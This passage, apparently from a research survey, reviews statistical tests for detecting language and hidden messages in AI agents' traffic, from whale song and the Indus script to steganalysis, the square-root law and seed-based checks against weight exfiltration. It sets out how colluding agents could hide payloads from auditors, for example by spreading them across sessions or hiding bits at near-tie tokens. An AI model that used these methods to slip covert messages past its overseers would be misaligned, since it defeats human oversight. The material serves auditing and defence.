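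The problem of units stopped the analysis of honeybee dances. A bee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food, and an early estimate put its content at about 12 bits. Paijmans, in *Building a linguistic corpus from bee dance data*, hoped to run a Zipf test on the dances, but their angles and durations vary continuously and don't divide into words. An auditor has the same difficulty finding units in a string that has no spaces.

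Two studies from 2025 extended the work to whales. In *Whale Song Shows Language-like Statistical Structure*, Arnon, Kirby and colleagues analysed eight years of humpback song. They cut the songs wherever the next sound became hard to predict from the one before, a cue that human infants use to find words in speech. The pieces followed a Zipf-like distribution. In *Language-like Efficiency in Whale Communication*, Youngblood compared 16 whale species with 51 human languages and found that 11 of the species followed Menzerath's law. Only five species had sounds that researchers had already sorted into types, so only those could be tested for the law of abbreviation, and two of them followed it.

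Neither study shows that whale songs have meanings the way sentences do. Arnon and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because it makes a song easier to learn and pass on. If so, music might acquire the same statistics as speech.

### The random typing objection

In the 1950s and 1960s, Benoit Mandelbrot, George Miller and Noam Chomsky pointed out that random typing also produces Zipf's law. *Parallels of human language in the behavior of bottlenose dolphins* (2016) describes this argument as a challenge to the law's relevance even for human language.

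Suppose a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, and each run of letters between spaces counts as a word. Every extra letter makes a particular word 27 times less likely. It also multiplies the number of possible words by 26. So each time the rank grows by a factor of 26, the frequency falls by a factor of 27, and the slope is

−log 27 / log 26 ≈ −1.01.

Random typing passes the law of abbreviation for the same reason, since its short words are the common ones.

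The plot can help distinguish the monkey from a writer. If all keys are equally likely, all 26 one-letter words are about equally common, followed by all 676 two-letter words at a lower frequency, and so on, so the plot resembles a staircase. Unequal key probabilities smooth the steps, however. *The span of correlations in dolphin whistle sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan, 2012) describes an even simpler imitation, which is to roll a loaded die with one side for each word, weighted by that word's real frequency. The die can match any frequency table perfectly, so no test based on frequencies alone can rule it out.

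Zipf's law may still have a deeper cause in real languages. Salge, Ay and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf's Law*, prove that it emerges when a language minimises a mixture of miscommunication and effort, provided the effort of using a word grows logarithmically with its rank, as one would expect for words built from letters. But an auditor needs a result that is much more likely with a language than without one, and aimless typing, city sizes and the distribution of wealth can all give the same slope as an efficient language. Paijmans reports the general view that a real language almost certainly fits Zipf's law, but that fitting it does not prove something is a language.

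### Testing the order of the symbols

Die rolls are independent of one another, so the auditor can rule out a die by showing that the order of the symbols matters. Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan did this for the dolphins. They took 1,398 whistles from 17 animals and, for each dolphin, calculated the mutual information between whistles one position apart, two positions apart, and so on. They then compared each result with the results from 10 million shuffled versions of that dolphin's whistles.

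At a distance of one, 7 of the 16 testable dolphins passed at the 5% level, compared with an average of 0.8 expected by chance. At a distance of two, 3 of 15 passed. Chance would produce 3 or more passes about 4% of the time, which is weak evidence because the study tested several distances. When a second method shuffled only the whistles found at the distance in question, the correlations reached back to the fourth previous whistle. The sequences averaged about three whistles, so the data could hardly have revealed correlations over longer distances.

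Passing this test is good evidence that the symbols were not generated independently, like rolls of a die. But it is much weaker evidence of a language, because many meaningless processes also have memory, including a model stuck in a loop, which would pass easily.

Human texts have correlations over much longer distances than sources where each symbol depends only on the last few. In those sources, the mutual information between two symbols shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each step between them. If it halves every time, it falls to about a millionth after 20 steps. In language it declines more like a power of the distance, so a word on one page still helps predict the words on the next. An auditor can plot the decline and compare it with the decline in shuffled copies of the same text, though reliable estimates take a lot of text. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Two halves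 of a meaningful text are statistically different*, note that simple random models can also reproduce this pattern. They also cite work that found long-range correlations in a dictionary, which has no narrative.

Deng and colleagues therefore looked for a property that depends on a text having a beginning and an end. They split 156 novels and 350 other texts in half. The first half had more distinct words in 72% of the novels and 64% of the other texts. After they shuffled the words, these figures dropped to 51% and 48%. The first half also contained more rare words and was harder to compress. They hypothesize that this happens because a writer introduces people, places and problems in the first half and reuses the words for them in the second.

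Reversing the order of the words gave a stronger result. In more than 97% of cases, the original compressed better than the reversed version, even though both contained the same words. This may be because neighbouring words form patterns, such as between the last letters of one word and the first letters of the next, and reversal separates those letters.

Comparing the halves of a single text provides little evidence of a meaningful narrative. A shuffled text has richer vocabulary in its first half about 50% of the time, so finding this in a suspect text multiplies the odds of a meaningful narrative by only 0.72/0.5, or about 1.4. The novels were also at least 10,000 words long, and Deng and colleagues left out letters, poems, lectures and story collections because these often lack a single narrative. A log of agent messages is much more like a bundle of letters than a novel, and its halves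 may differ simply because the agents changed tasks.

### The Indus script dispute

Archaeologists have found thousands of short rows of signs on seals and other objects from the Indus civilisation, which flourished more than 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. Nobody has deciphered them. An average row has about five signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (2004) that the signs were not writing.

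Rao, Yadav and colleagues replied in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* (2009). They calculated how uncertain each sign was given the one before, starting with the most common signs and gradually including rarer ones. They did the same for English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil and Sumerian, and for DNA, proteins and a Fortran program. They also made two artificial systems, one with signs in random order and one with signs in a nearly fixed order. The results for the Indus script were close to those for the languages and far from those for both artificial systems.

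Richard Sproat objected in 2010 that the artificial systems were extremes that no real set of symbols resembles. Other critics pointed out that a source with no ordering rules could fall between them if some of its signs were more common than others. The standard list has 417 Indus signs. The uncertainty about the next sign would be 8.7 bits if all were equally common and independent, and 0 if their order were completely fixed. Signs drawn independently from an exact Zipf distribution would fall between these extremes, at 6.7 bits, purely because their frequencies are uneven.

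Rao and colleagues replied in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* (2010) that they had never treated entropy as proof, only as one piece of inductive evidence among several. Other evidence includes the tendency of certain signs to appear at the start or end of a row, and the unusual order of Indus signs on seals from West Asia, as might happen if someone were writing a different language. They also measured the entropy of blocks of up to six signs. The Indus texts were again close to the languages and separate from DNA, proteins, Fortran and a Beethoven sonata. Drawing each sign independently could not easily produce the results for these longer blocks.

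Sproat's *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014) then examined real symbols that are not writing, including totem poles, symbols of Mesopotamian gods, decorative stars on Pennsylvania barns, and the icons in weather forecasts. The entropy tests, as published, did not reliably separate these from writing. Two other measures, one based on how symbols repeat, did much better, and both grouped the Indus signs with the systems that are not writing.

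The dispute continues, and a statistical test is unlikely to settle it with texts this short. It shows auditors why the choice of controls matters. Suppose 95% of languages fall within some entropy range. If only 5% of the non-language alternatives do, a result in that range multiplies the odds that the text is a language by 19. If 60% do, it multiplies them by less than 1.6. DNA and random symbols are easy to distinguish from language. For agents, the hard alternatives to rule out are machine text such as tool calls, status codes and configuration files, which have common and rare symbols and strict rules of order but no hidden message.

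### Recovering a message's format

In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) tackled the narrower question of how the sender laid out the data. Their main example was the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. It was a picture of 1,679 bits in 23 columns and 73 rows, sent as one long string. The senders chose 23 and 73 because they are prime, so the bits can form only two rectangles with more than one row and column.

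Zenil and colleagues arranged the string at many different widths instead of relying on that clue. They allowed up to 1% of the bits to be left over and estimated the complexity of each arrangement. The picture looked random at most widths, but at the correct width its lines and shapes reappeared and the complexity dropped sharply.

They compared three estimates of complexity: entropy, the size of a compressed file, and the block decomposition method. The last divides the grid into small blocks and scores each one using a table built from the output of very short computer programs. A block counts as simple if many of these programs print it. The method then adds up the blocks' scores. Of the three estimates, block decomposition showed the clearest drop in complexity.

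When Zenil and colleagues randomised 3% of the bits in the original picture, which changes about half of those bits, a small drop remained, but it disappeared with more noise. The method worked much better on noisy versions when they enlarged the picture so that each bit became a six-by-six square.

An auditor might use this to find the row length in an unexplained block of data. The method works only if the data is compressible, since an encrypted picture looks equally random at every width. Zenil and colleagues also assume that the sender is not trying to deceive the receiver. A table of temperature readings would give a drop too, so finding a format does not show that two agents were communicating.

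### Feeding sounds to a language model

Yu (2025), in *An Exploratory Framework for Future SETI Applications*, asked whether a signal could provoke structured output from a language model without anyone decoding the signal first. Yu used GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, trained only on English text. Yu took ten 12-second clips each of English speech, humpback whales, willow warblers and computer-generated white noise. Software converted each clip into a series of symbols by grouping similar sounds, and Yu gave the symbols to GPT-2 as a prompt.

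Yu then scored the model's continuation:

score = 2(1 − entropy) + 1.5 × syntax + compression − 0.5 × repetition.

Entropy here is the model's average uncertainty about its next token. The syntax score is higher when the text is easy for GPT-2 to predict. Compression is the share of the text that a compressor removes, and repetition measures how many tokens recur.

| Input | Average score | Standard deviation |
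|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Human speech | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Willow warbler | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Humpback whale | 1.51 | 0.88 |

Yu concludes that language models may detect hidden structure in data that has no conventional meaning. But the score can't show whether data contains language, because speech, the only input that certainly did, scored only slightly above noise and far below birdsong. Yu partly accepts this and describes the score as a detector of dense patterns.

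Even that is uncertain. The whale clips came from two recordings, which averaged 0.68 and 2.34, a gap more than six times the one between speech and noise. The recordings might differ because of the songs, or just because of background sounds and equipment. The ten clips for each of the other inputs came from a single recording, so they show little about how much speech or birdsong varies. White noise is also an easy control. A refrigerator's hum would have been a harder one, because it is regular but carries no message.

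The score describes GPT-2's output, which can include structure that the model itself added. *Beyond the Beacon* warns more generally that decoding systems may appear to succeed because of assumptions built into them. An auditor who wants to use a language model could more simply measure the surprisal of the suspect text itself.

### Languages that trained agents invent

SETI researchers have also looked to machines for examples of unfamiliar languages. *Teaching Machines to Recognize a Message From the Stars* (Blue Marble Space, 2026) describes how John Elliott of the University of St Andrews compares human languages, dolphin whistles and languages invented by robots to look for mathematical features they all share. Experiments with trained agents suggest that the languages they invent lack some familiar features.

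In the usual experiment, one neural network sees an object and sends a string of symbols to a second network, which has to identify the object. Training rewards both networks for a correct answer. The symbols have no meaning at first, so any code that works must have developed during training.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested such a code for Zipf's law of abbreviation in *Anti-efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (2019). They made some inputs much more common than others and expected the common ones to get short messages. Instead, the most frequent inputs got the longest messages, and messages in general were close to the maximum length. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and the sender was not penalized for length. When the researchers added a penalty, the code began to follow the law. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux got a similar result in *LazImpa*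 (2020) by making the sender increasingly "lazy" and having the receiver guess as early as possible.

In *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (2023), Ueda, Ishii and Miyao looked for words in messages between AI agents. The linguist Zellig Harris had observed that the next sound becomes easier to predict as a word goes on, then suddenly harder when the word ends. After "elephan", the next letter is almost certainly "t", but the word after "elephant" could begin with almost any letter. An auditor can therefore place a boundary wherever uncertainty about the next symbol jumps. The agents' messages met some of the conditions for this method, but the pieces it produced did not behave like meaningful words.

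In *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020), the three most frequent messages from agents in a simple navigation task were ffffhhha, ffffffbb and fffffbbb, which made up 11.67%, 9.10% and 8.50% of the traffic. Under Zipf's law, the second and third would have made up about 5.8% and 3.9%. The strings look like meaningless repetition, but the receiver always took one first action after the first message and a different one after the other two. Three messages are too few to fit a distribution properly, but they suggest that a working code can lack the frequency pattern of a language.

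A code can fail all these tests because its users had no reason to be brief or to build messages from reusable words. It is more likely to pass if its users must save time or tokens. Agents based on language models differ because they start with human language. For example, the jargon in the Emergence towns was mostly English words, so it would probably fit Zipf's law whether or not it carried anything hidden.

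### Codes whose rules keep changing

Every test so far pools many messages and assumes they follow the same rules. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) notes that Shannon's theory also assumes fixed rules known to both sides, whereas people's private rules can drift apart.

The University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common* describes an Oxford doctoral student's idea of self-modifying communication, in which messages change the rules for interpreting later messages. In the student's example, a sender transmits "I like like". The repeated word is an instruction to predict the rest of the sentence. The receiver works out the meaning, and both sides update a shared model of what the sender is likely to say. The next repetition triggers a prediction from the updated model, so the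 same words can mean something else. The participants could have a coherent conversation that an outsider would take for noise.

A toy code shows which tests this defeats. Two agents have four commands, numbered 0 to 3. To send a command, an agent adds its number to the numbers of all earlier commands and transmits the remainder after dividing by 4. If command 1 means "wait", four waits in a row appear as 1, 2, 3, 0. Suppose 70% of commands are "wait" and the other three commands make up 10% each. Over a long log, all four symbols still appear equally often. Their entropy is the maximum of 2 bits, the Zipf slope is almost flat, and a glossary that gives each symbol one meaning fails.

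Conditional entropy still exposes this code. The difference between neighbouring symbols reveals the command, so once the last symbol is known, the uncertainty about the next is only 1.36 bits. But if the rule depended on the whole conversation, or on a memory that the log doesn't record, neighbouring symbols might show no relationship. More messages would not necessarily help, because each would follow a slightly different code and pooling them would obscure the patterns.

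The student suggests that AI systems with persistent memory and long shared histories could, in theory, move in this direction. Some programs already adjust to how a partner reads their signals. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) includes one that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a cooking game. The program keeps several guesses about how its partner interprets each signal. When the partner starts a dish, the program strengthens the guesses that predicted the chosen ingredient and weakens the rest. It also mixes in 15% of its original assumptions each time, which helps it follow a partner whose habits change. Anyone can read these rules in the code, so they are much easier to audit than an unwritten understanding between two models.

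The student also has doubts about the idea, because a single misunderstanding would corrupt the shared model and the receiver would decode later messages with the wrong rules. That would be a serious weakness across interstellar space but matters less between agents on a reliable network, although an agent that loses part of its memory could have the same problem.

In simulations, agents tend to settle on stable conventions. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (2020) found that when two agents adapted to each other, they kept the parts of their code that worked and improved the rest. The student concedes that stability may be a general requirement for reliable communication rather than a human preference. The student also offers no evidence that any current AI system uses a self-modifying code.

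## Looking for a hidden payload in ordinary text

When an agent writes fluent English, its messages contain nothing strange for an auditor to sort or decode. Any payload is in choices that every writer has to make, such as whether to use "large" or "big", or whether to end with a full stop. No single choice is suspicious, so the auditor can only compare how often each choice appears in the agent's messages with how often it appears in innocent traffic. Steganalysis is largely about making this comparison well.

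### What it means for a payload to be undetectable

Cachin turned the comparison into a definition of security. A method of hiding payloads is ε-secure if

D(P_innocent‖P_payload) ≤ ε,

where the two distributions describe traffic without and with a payload. When ε is zero, the method is perfectly secure, and neither more text nor more computing power helps the auditor.

According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender can achieve this only by knowing the distribution of innocent traffic, which nobody knows perfectly for photographs or other digital media. Language models remove this obstacle because a sender with access to the model can read the probability of every possible next token. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists several methods that leave these probabilities unchanged at every step. These methods still have practical problems, such as the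 receiver dividing the text into tokens differently from the sender and recovering the wrong payload. The survey describes combining zero relative entropy, error-free recovery and low compute use as an open problem.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proposed a definition that takes the auditor's limited computing power into account. They describe a game in which the warden first draws as many samples of innocent traffic as it likes. It then gets access to a second source, which produces either more innocent traffic or traffic carrying payloads of the warden's choice, and has to decide which. The warden's advantage is

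|P(alarm | payload) − P(alarm | innocent)|,

which is the gap between recall and the false-positive rate. In the earlier full-stop test on 20 messages, it was 97.9% − 1.1%, or 96.8 percentage points. A method is secure in this sense if no warden with a limited amount of time and data can get more than a tiny advantage.

Hopper and colleagues proved that such methods exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The proof turns any warden that detects the payload into a program that breaks the underlying cipher, so detection would be at least as hard as breaking that cipher. It also assumes that the sender can draw independent samples of innocent traffic on demand. Hopper and colleagues warned that a person might not be able to do this, and that a real warden would exploit that weakness. A language model,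 however, can produce any number of alternative replies to the same prompt.

### The ceiling on detection

Many hiding methods are imperfect, and relative entropy limits how well any detector can do against them. Every test picks out a group of outputs that set off the alarm, and the gap between recall and the false-positive rate is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to that group. It cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference for any group of outputs. A result called Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(D/2), so

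recall ≤ false-positive rate + √(D/2).

Here D is in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In the full-stop example, D is 0.53 bits per message, or 0.37 nats, so recall on a single message can be at most 43 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The best single-message test, which raises the alarm whenever the full stop is missing, has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%. This gap of 40 points is only slightly below the ceiling.

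Ghanem applies the ceiling to colluding agents and works out what a cautious sender would need. If D is 0.005 nats, √(0.005/2) is 0.05, so the auditor can do at most 5 percentage points better than chance. With a false-positive rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 6%. These limits apply to every possible detector that works from the same evidence.

The limit of 0.005 nats applies to everything the auditor sees, taken together. Relative entropy adds up across independent messages, so a sender of 1,000 messages can use only 0.000005 nats per message. In the full-stop example, a sender could raise the chance of omitting the full stop from 10% to about 13% if it sent one message, but only to about 10.1% per message if it sent 1,000.

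A hidden payload is harder to detect when part of the log is missing. Ghanem shows that an auditor who sees a share ρ of independent messages has to replace D with ρD. Seeing a quarter of the messages therefore halves the auditor's maximum advantage, from 5 points to 2.5.

### The square-root law

Increasing the number of messages from one to 1,000 reduced the permitted change in the omission rate by a factor of about 32. This is the square root of 1,000, because relative entropy grows with the square of a small change in the rate.

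Suppose the sender hides one bit in each of m messages, chosen at random from a total of n. Those messages omit the full stop half the time instead of 10% of the time, so the overall omission rate rises by 0.4 × m/n. The total relative entropy is then about

n × (0.4m/n)² / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.89 m²/n.

To keep this below 0.005 nats, m can be at most 0.075√n.

| Messages sent | Bits the sender can hide | Share of messages used |
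|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 75 | 0.0075% |
| 100,000,000 | 750 | 0.00075% |

Under the square-root law of steganography, a sender who sends 100 times as many messages can hide only ten times as much without becoming easier to detect. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves the law for a simple source of independent bits. If the payload grows more slowly than the square root of the number of bits sent, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. If it grows faster, an auditor can eventually reach any desired accuracy by counting the ones and setting a threshold.

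Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to sources in which each symbol depends on the one before, which is a little closer to real text. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adds experiments with three real hiding methods, and Ker reports that detectors at the time performed in line with the law. The sender and receiver also need a shared secret key that grows at least in proportion to the payload. Ker shows that if the key is too short, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists even for payloads that would otherwise be small enough to escape detection under the law.

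The law does not cover every kind of hiding. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because some models allow the payload to grow in proportion to the traffic. The difference seems to come from disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic. According to Filler, Ker and Fridrich, the safe payload is proportional to the traffic when hiding is perfect, but grows only with the square root of the traffic when it is imperfect.

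### Can a fixed covert rate stay hidden?

Ghanem claims that, for any false-positive rate, there is a positive covert rate, in bits per round, below which detection is infeasible. This contradicts the square-root law if the hiding is imperfect and the auditor can keep collecting messages.

Suppose the full-stop sender hides a bit in 1% of its messages and never stops. Its omission rate rises from 10% to 10.4%, a change nobody would notice by reading. An auditor who counts missing full stops, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, would have roughly this recall:

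| Messages counted | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

A sender that hid a bit in only 0.1% of its messages could send 100 times as many before detection became a concern, but it would still leak at a fixed rate, and the auditor would eventually catch it. Ghanem's ceiling is correct, but it depends on the relative entropy of the whole log, which keeps growing as long as each message adds a little.

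The claim does hold for perfect hiding, since zeros add up to zero. It also holds if the auditor must decide after a fixed number of rounds. In Ghanem's chart, the boundary is at about one bit per round for agents without tools, but the numbers are placeholders for an experiment that has not yet been done.

The auditor also has to know which messages to combine. A sender that spreads its payload over many sessions or accounts can keep the amount in each below what a test can detect, and Ghanem identifies this as a practical way to evade detection. Stable identifiers for agents across sessions would let the auditor combine the evidence. Even then, the best way to combine it depends on how the sender spread the payload, and in 2010 Ker knew of no good general strategy.

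### Word counts, classifiers and language models

The oldest detectors use statistics that a person has chosen, such as word frequencies, sentence lengths or the use of rare synonyms. They can work well against methods that edit an existing text. For example, if a sender replaces "big" with "large" to represent a 1, the balance between the two words may change, or "large" may appear in phrases where people rarely use it.

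*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes two simple filters of this kind that a company could use to detect data being smuggled out through a model's replies. One flags surface patterns such as long runs of digits, which a sender can avoid by turning numbers into words. The other uses a language model to flag text with unusually high perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits per token. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A sender can pass this filter by choosing only among likely words.

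Hiding a payload in text that a model generates from scratch also leaves fewer traces than editing existing text. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang et al., 2024) reports that conventional methods struggle to measure the changes this kind of hiding makes, and that researchers have therefore moved to deep learning. The auditor gives a neural network many examples labelled "innocent" or "payload", and the network learns which features separate them. Most recent detectors start from BERT, an older language model that turns each word into numbers reflecting its context.

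Large language models have so far helped more with hiding messages than with detecting them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* covers 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, but lists only five of the detection methods as adaptable to large language models. Four of the five require training the model further. The fifth puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and asks the model whether new text contains a hidden message.

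Detectors have performed poorly in recent tests on machine-written text. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) used the model Qwen2.5-7B to write 1,000 texts with payloads and 1,000 without. Three trained detectors, all using BERT, had error rates close to 50%, the same as guessing. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, tested detectors based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa on text from three language models and got accuracies around 50%. In the same study, three people struggled to tell 250 texts with payloads from 250 without.

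Both papers present a new hiding method, so the researchers had no particular reason to build the strongest possible detector. The 2025 experiment trained each detector on only 1,200 texts and tested it on 400. A test of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it could miss a small but real advantage over guessing, which an auditor could build up over thousands of messages. The survey found that the five detectors used most often to evaluate generative hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020. If such detectors reach only 50% accuracy, that is weak evidence that a payload would escape a better one. For a method with zero relative entropy, however, theory predicts 50% accuracy for every detector.

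With imperfect hiding, a larger payload usually disturbs the text more and is easier to detect. Payload size doesn't affect detection when the hiding is perfect, up to the entropy of the text, which is the most the text can carry. A detection accuracy figure therefore means little without the payload in bits per token and the number of tokens tested.

The training text matters as much. The survey lists film reviews, tweets and news as the usual material for evaluating detectors. If people wrote the innocent examples and a model wrote the payload examples, a detector may learn to recognise machine writing, and would then flag every message from an AI agent. The 2025 experiment avoided this by using the same model for both groups. An auditor should do the same, then test the detector on a subject, a prompt and a hiding method that were absent from its training. The drop in recall at the same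 false-positive rate shows how much to trust the original score.

### Recomputing each token's probability

An operator who runs the model can give it the original prompt and reply, and read off the probability of every token in the reply. These probabilities are a better baseline than a collection of old messages. Computing them takes a single pass through the text, which is several times faster than generating it.

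The average surprisal of the reply should then match what the model normally produces. Altering the choice of tokens may make it too high or too low, but the sender can correct for that. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested this check on a model that had been secretly replaced with a cheaper, compressed version. They adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, until the average surprisal matched the original model's. Detectors based on average surprisal then performed close to chance.

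This check has a basic weakness because many replies are plausible. A model answering a question about the sky could write "blue" or "grey" with reasonable probability, and a sender can encode a payload in that choice.

### Regenerating the output from its seed

The operator can remove most of this freedom by recording the random seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should pick the same token every time.

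Many systems choose tokens with the Gumbel-max method. The model gives each token a score, and the software adds a random number derived from the seed, then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "blue" scores 2.0 and "grey" 1.6, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.8, so the reply should contain "grey". If the log contains "blue", the operator has found a mismatch with a margin of 0.5, even though "blue" was the more probable word.

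Honest systems also produce some mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a busy server may add them in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the scores slightly, which can reverse a near-tie between tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random choice of tokens, and produced 80 different outputs. Because one changed token alters everything after it, the operator checks each position using the words that came before it in the original reply, rather than letting the model write a new one. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

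Rinberg and colleagues used this check against an attacker who has taken over a server and is smuggling out the model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside ordinary replies. They counted how many tokens the check would accept at each position and used those counts to calculate the most information any code could carry. The attacker can send nothing at a position with only one acceptable token, and at most one bit at a position with two. In their experiments, about 2% of positions were open to rounding differences. With two acceptable tokens at each of those, a 500-token reply could carry about 10 bits.

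For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model, which might otherwise take a day, would then take more than 200 days. This assumes that the logs are trustworthy and that the attacker cannot predict which replies the operator will check.

The false-positive rate is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% per token would produce at least one false flag in about 99% of 500-token replies, compared with about 5% at a rate of 0.01%.

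Karvonen and colleagues tested what happens when the operator checks replies on different hardware. They were looking for faults, not payloads, but one of their simulated faults resembles a sparse payload. For 1% of tokens, the software picked one of the model's top two choices at random, ignoring which one the model preferred. They could detect this reliably with Llama 3.1 8B, but not with Qwen3-30B-A3B when they used the average score at a 1% false-positive rate and the innocent baseline included two types of graphics chip. Giving more weight to rare, large mismatches restored good performance.

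### How small a payload the seed check can catch

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the seed check against real payloads of different sizes. Counting replies with a mismatch would have been almost useless, because 41% to 87% of innocent replies had at least one, depending on the model. They also used the margin, because mismatches made up 10% to 40% of innocent tokens among the closest ties but less than 0.1% at the widest margins.

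Their detector keeps a running evidence score for each of seven margins, like the score described earlier for watching agents over weeks. Suppose at most 5% of innocent replies contain a mismatch above a certain margin. The detector might multiply the score by 5.75 when a reply contains one and by 0.75 when it does not. Innocent traffic does not raise the score on average, since 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1, but a sender that causes extra mismatches does. The detector raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the operator keeps watching, as long as new innocent traffic resembles the calibration sample.

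The researchers first tried a sender that could see the model's scores but not the seed. It hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the detector caught it in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 replies. They then gave the sender the seed so it could hide data only at near-ties where an innocent mismatch was plausible. The table gives the share of trials in which the detector caught this sender within 250 replies.

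| Model | Small payload | Medium payload | Large payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

These results depend on the model as well as the payload size. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced three to four times as many innocent mismatches per token as the other two models, including more at wide margins, which made the hidden payload harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, so a small rounding difference might change which parts process a token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because four models are too few to test it.

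No innocent trial set off the alarm. However, the researchers created the 1,000 trials for each setting by resampling a much smaller set of replies, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would be. The 1% limit comes from the mathematics and doesn't depend on these results.

They also tested the rule that Rinberg and colleagues had proposed for single tokens, which classes a token as dangerous if it is both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top choices. They raised the alarm at the first dangerous token. Against the sender without the seed, this missed every payload because the sender had used only top choices. It also raised a false alarm in every innocent trial, because rounding differences occasionally produced a token that met both conditions. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine results from many tokens, so the test mainly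 shows that stopping at the first flagged token is a bad way to combine them.

The payloads that went undetected were small, but many secrets are small too. The undetected sender on Qwen3-30B-A3B hid 0.03 bits per token, so it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 30 replies of about 280 tokens each. A terabyte of model weights would take more than 250 trillion tokens at that rate. Colluding agents may need to send even less than a key, since one to three bits per round are enough to agree on a winner in the auctions and peer reviews that Ghanem proposes as tests.

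### When the model itself is the sender

The seed check catches interference with a model's output, but not a payload that comes from the model itself. If an agent uses "large" instead of "big" as a signal to its partner, that preference is already in the model's probabilities. An operator who reruns the same model with the same prompt and seed will therefore get matching tokens. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method offers no defense when leaking is the model's intended behavior.

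A perfect match is still useful because it rules out a tampered server and narrows the search to the model and its prompt. The operator could then compare the probabilities with those from a trusted model, or from the same model with the private information removed from its prompt. A difference would show that something had influenced the choice of words, though the difference might be an innocent change in style or content.

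An auditor who cannot run the model, as when the agents belong to different companies, cannot use these checks either. Karvonen and colleagues describe one partial exception. If the model's weights are public, an outsider can ask a provider to run it at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and needs no seed, and then compare the replies with those of a trusted copy. This would expose a provider that alters its replies to the test queries, but not two agents that agree on a code. Theoretical work in 2026, including work by Anwar and colleagues, shows that transcripts alone cannot rule out a hidden conversation.

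## Testing whether messages change what the receiver does

An auditor who can rerun the agents can change a message and see whether the receiver acts differently. This test doesn't depend on how the message looks, so it works on both gibberish and fluent English, and it requires no decoding. If changing the messages never alters what the receiver does, they are not communicating anything to it, even if they look suspicious.

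### Signaling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished positive signaling from positive listening, which are often hard to tell apart in a log. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do. Another agent shows positive listening if those messages change its behavior. Communication needs both, because a receiver can ignore even a very informative message, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out.

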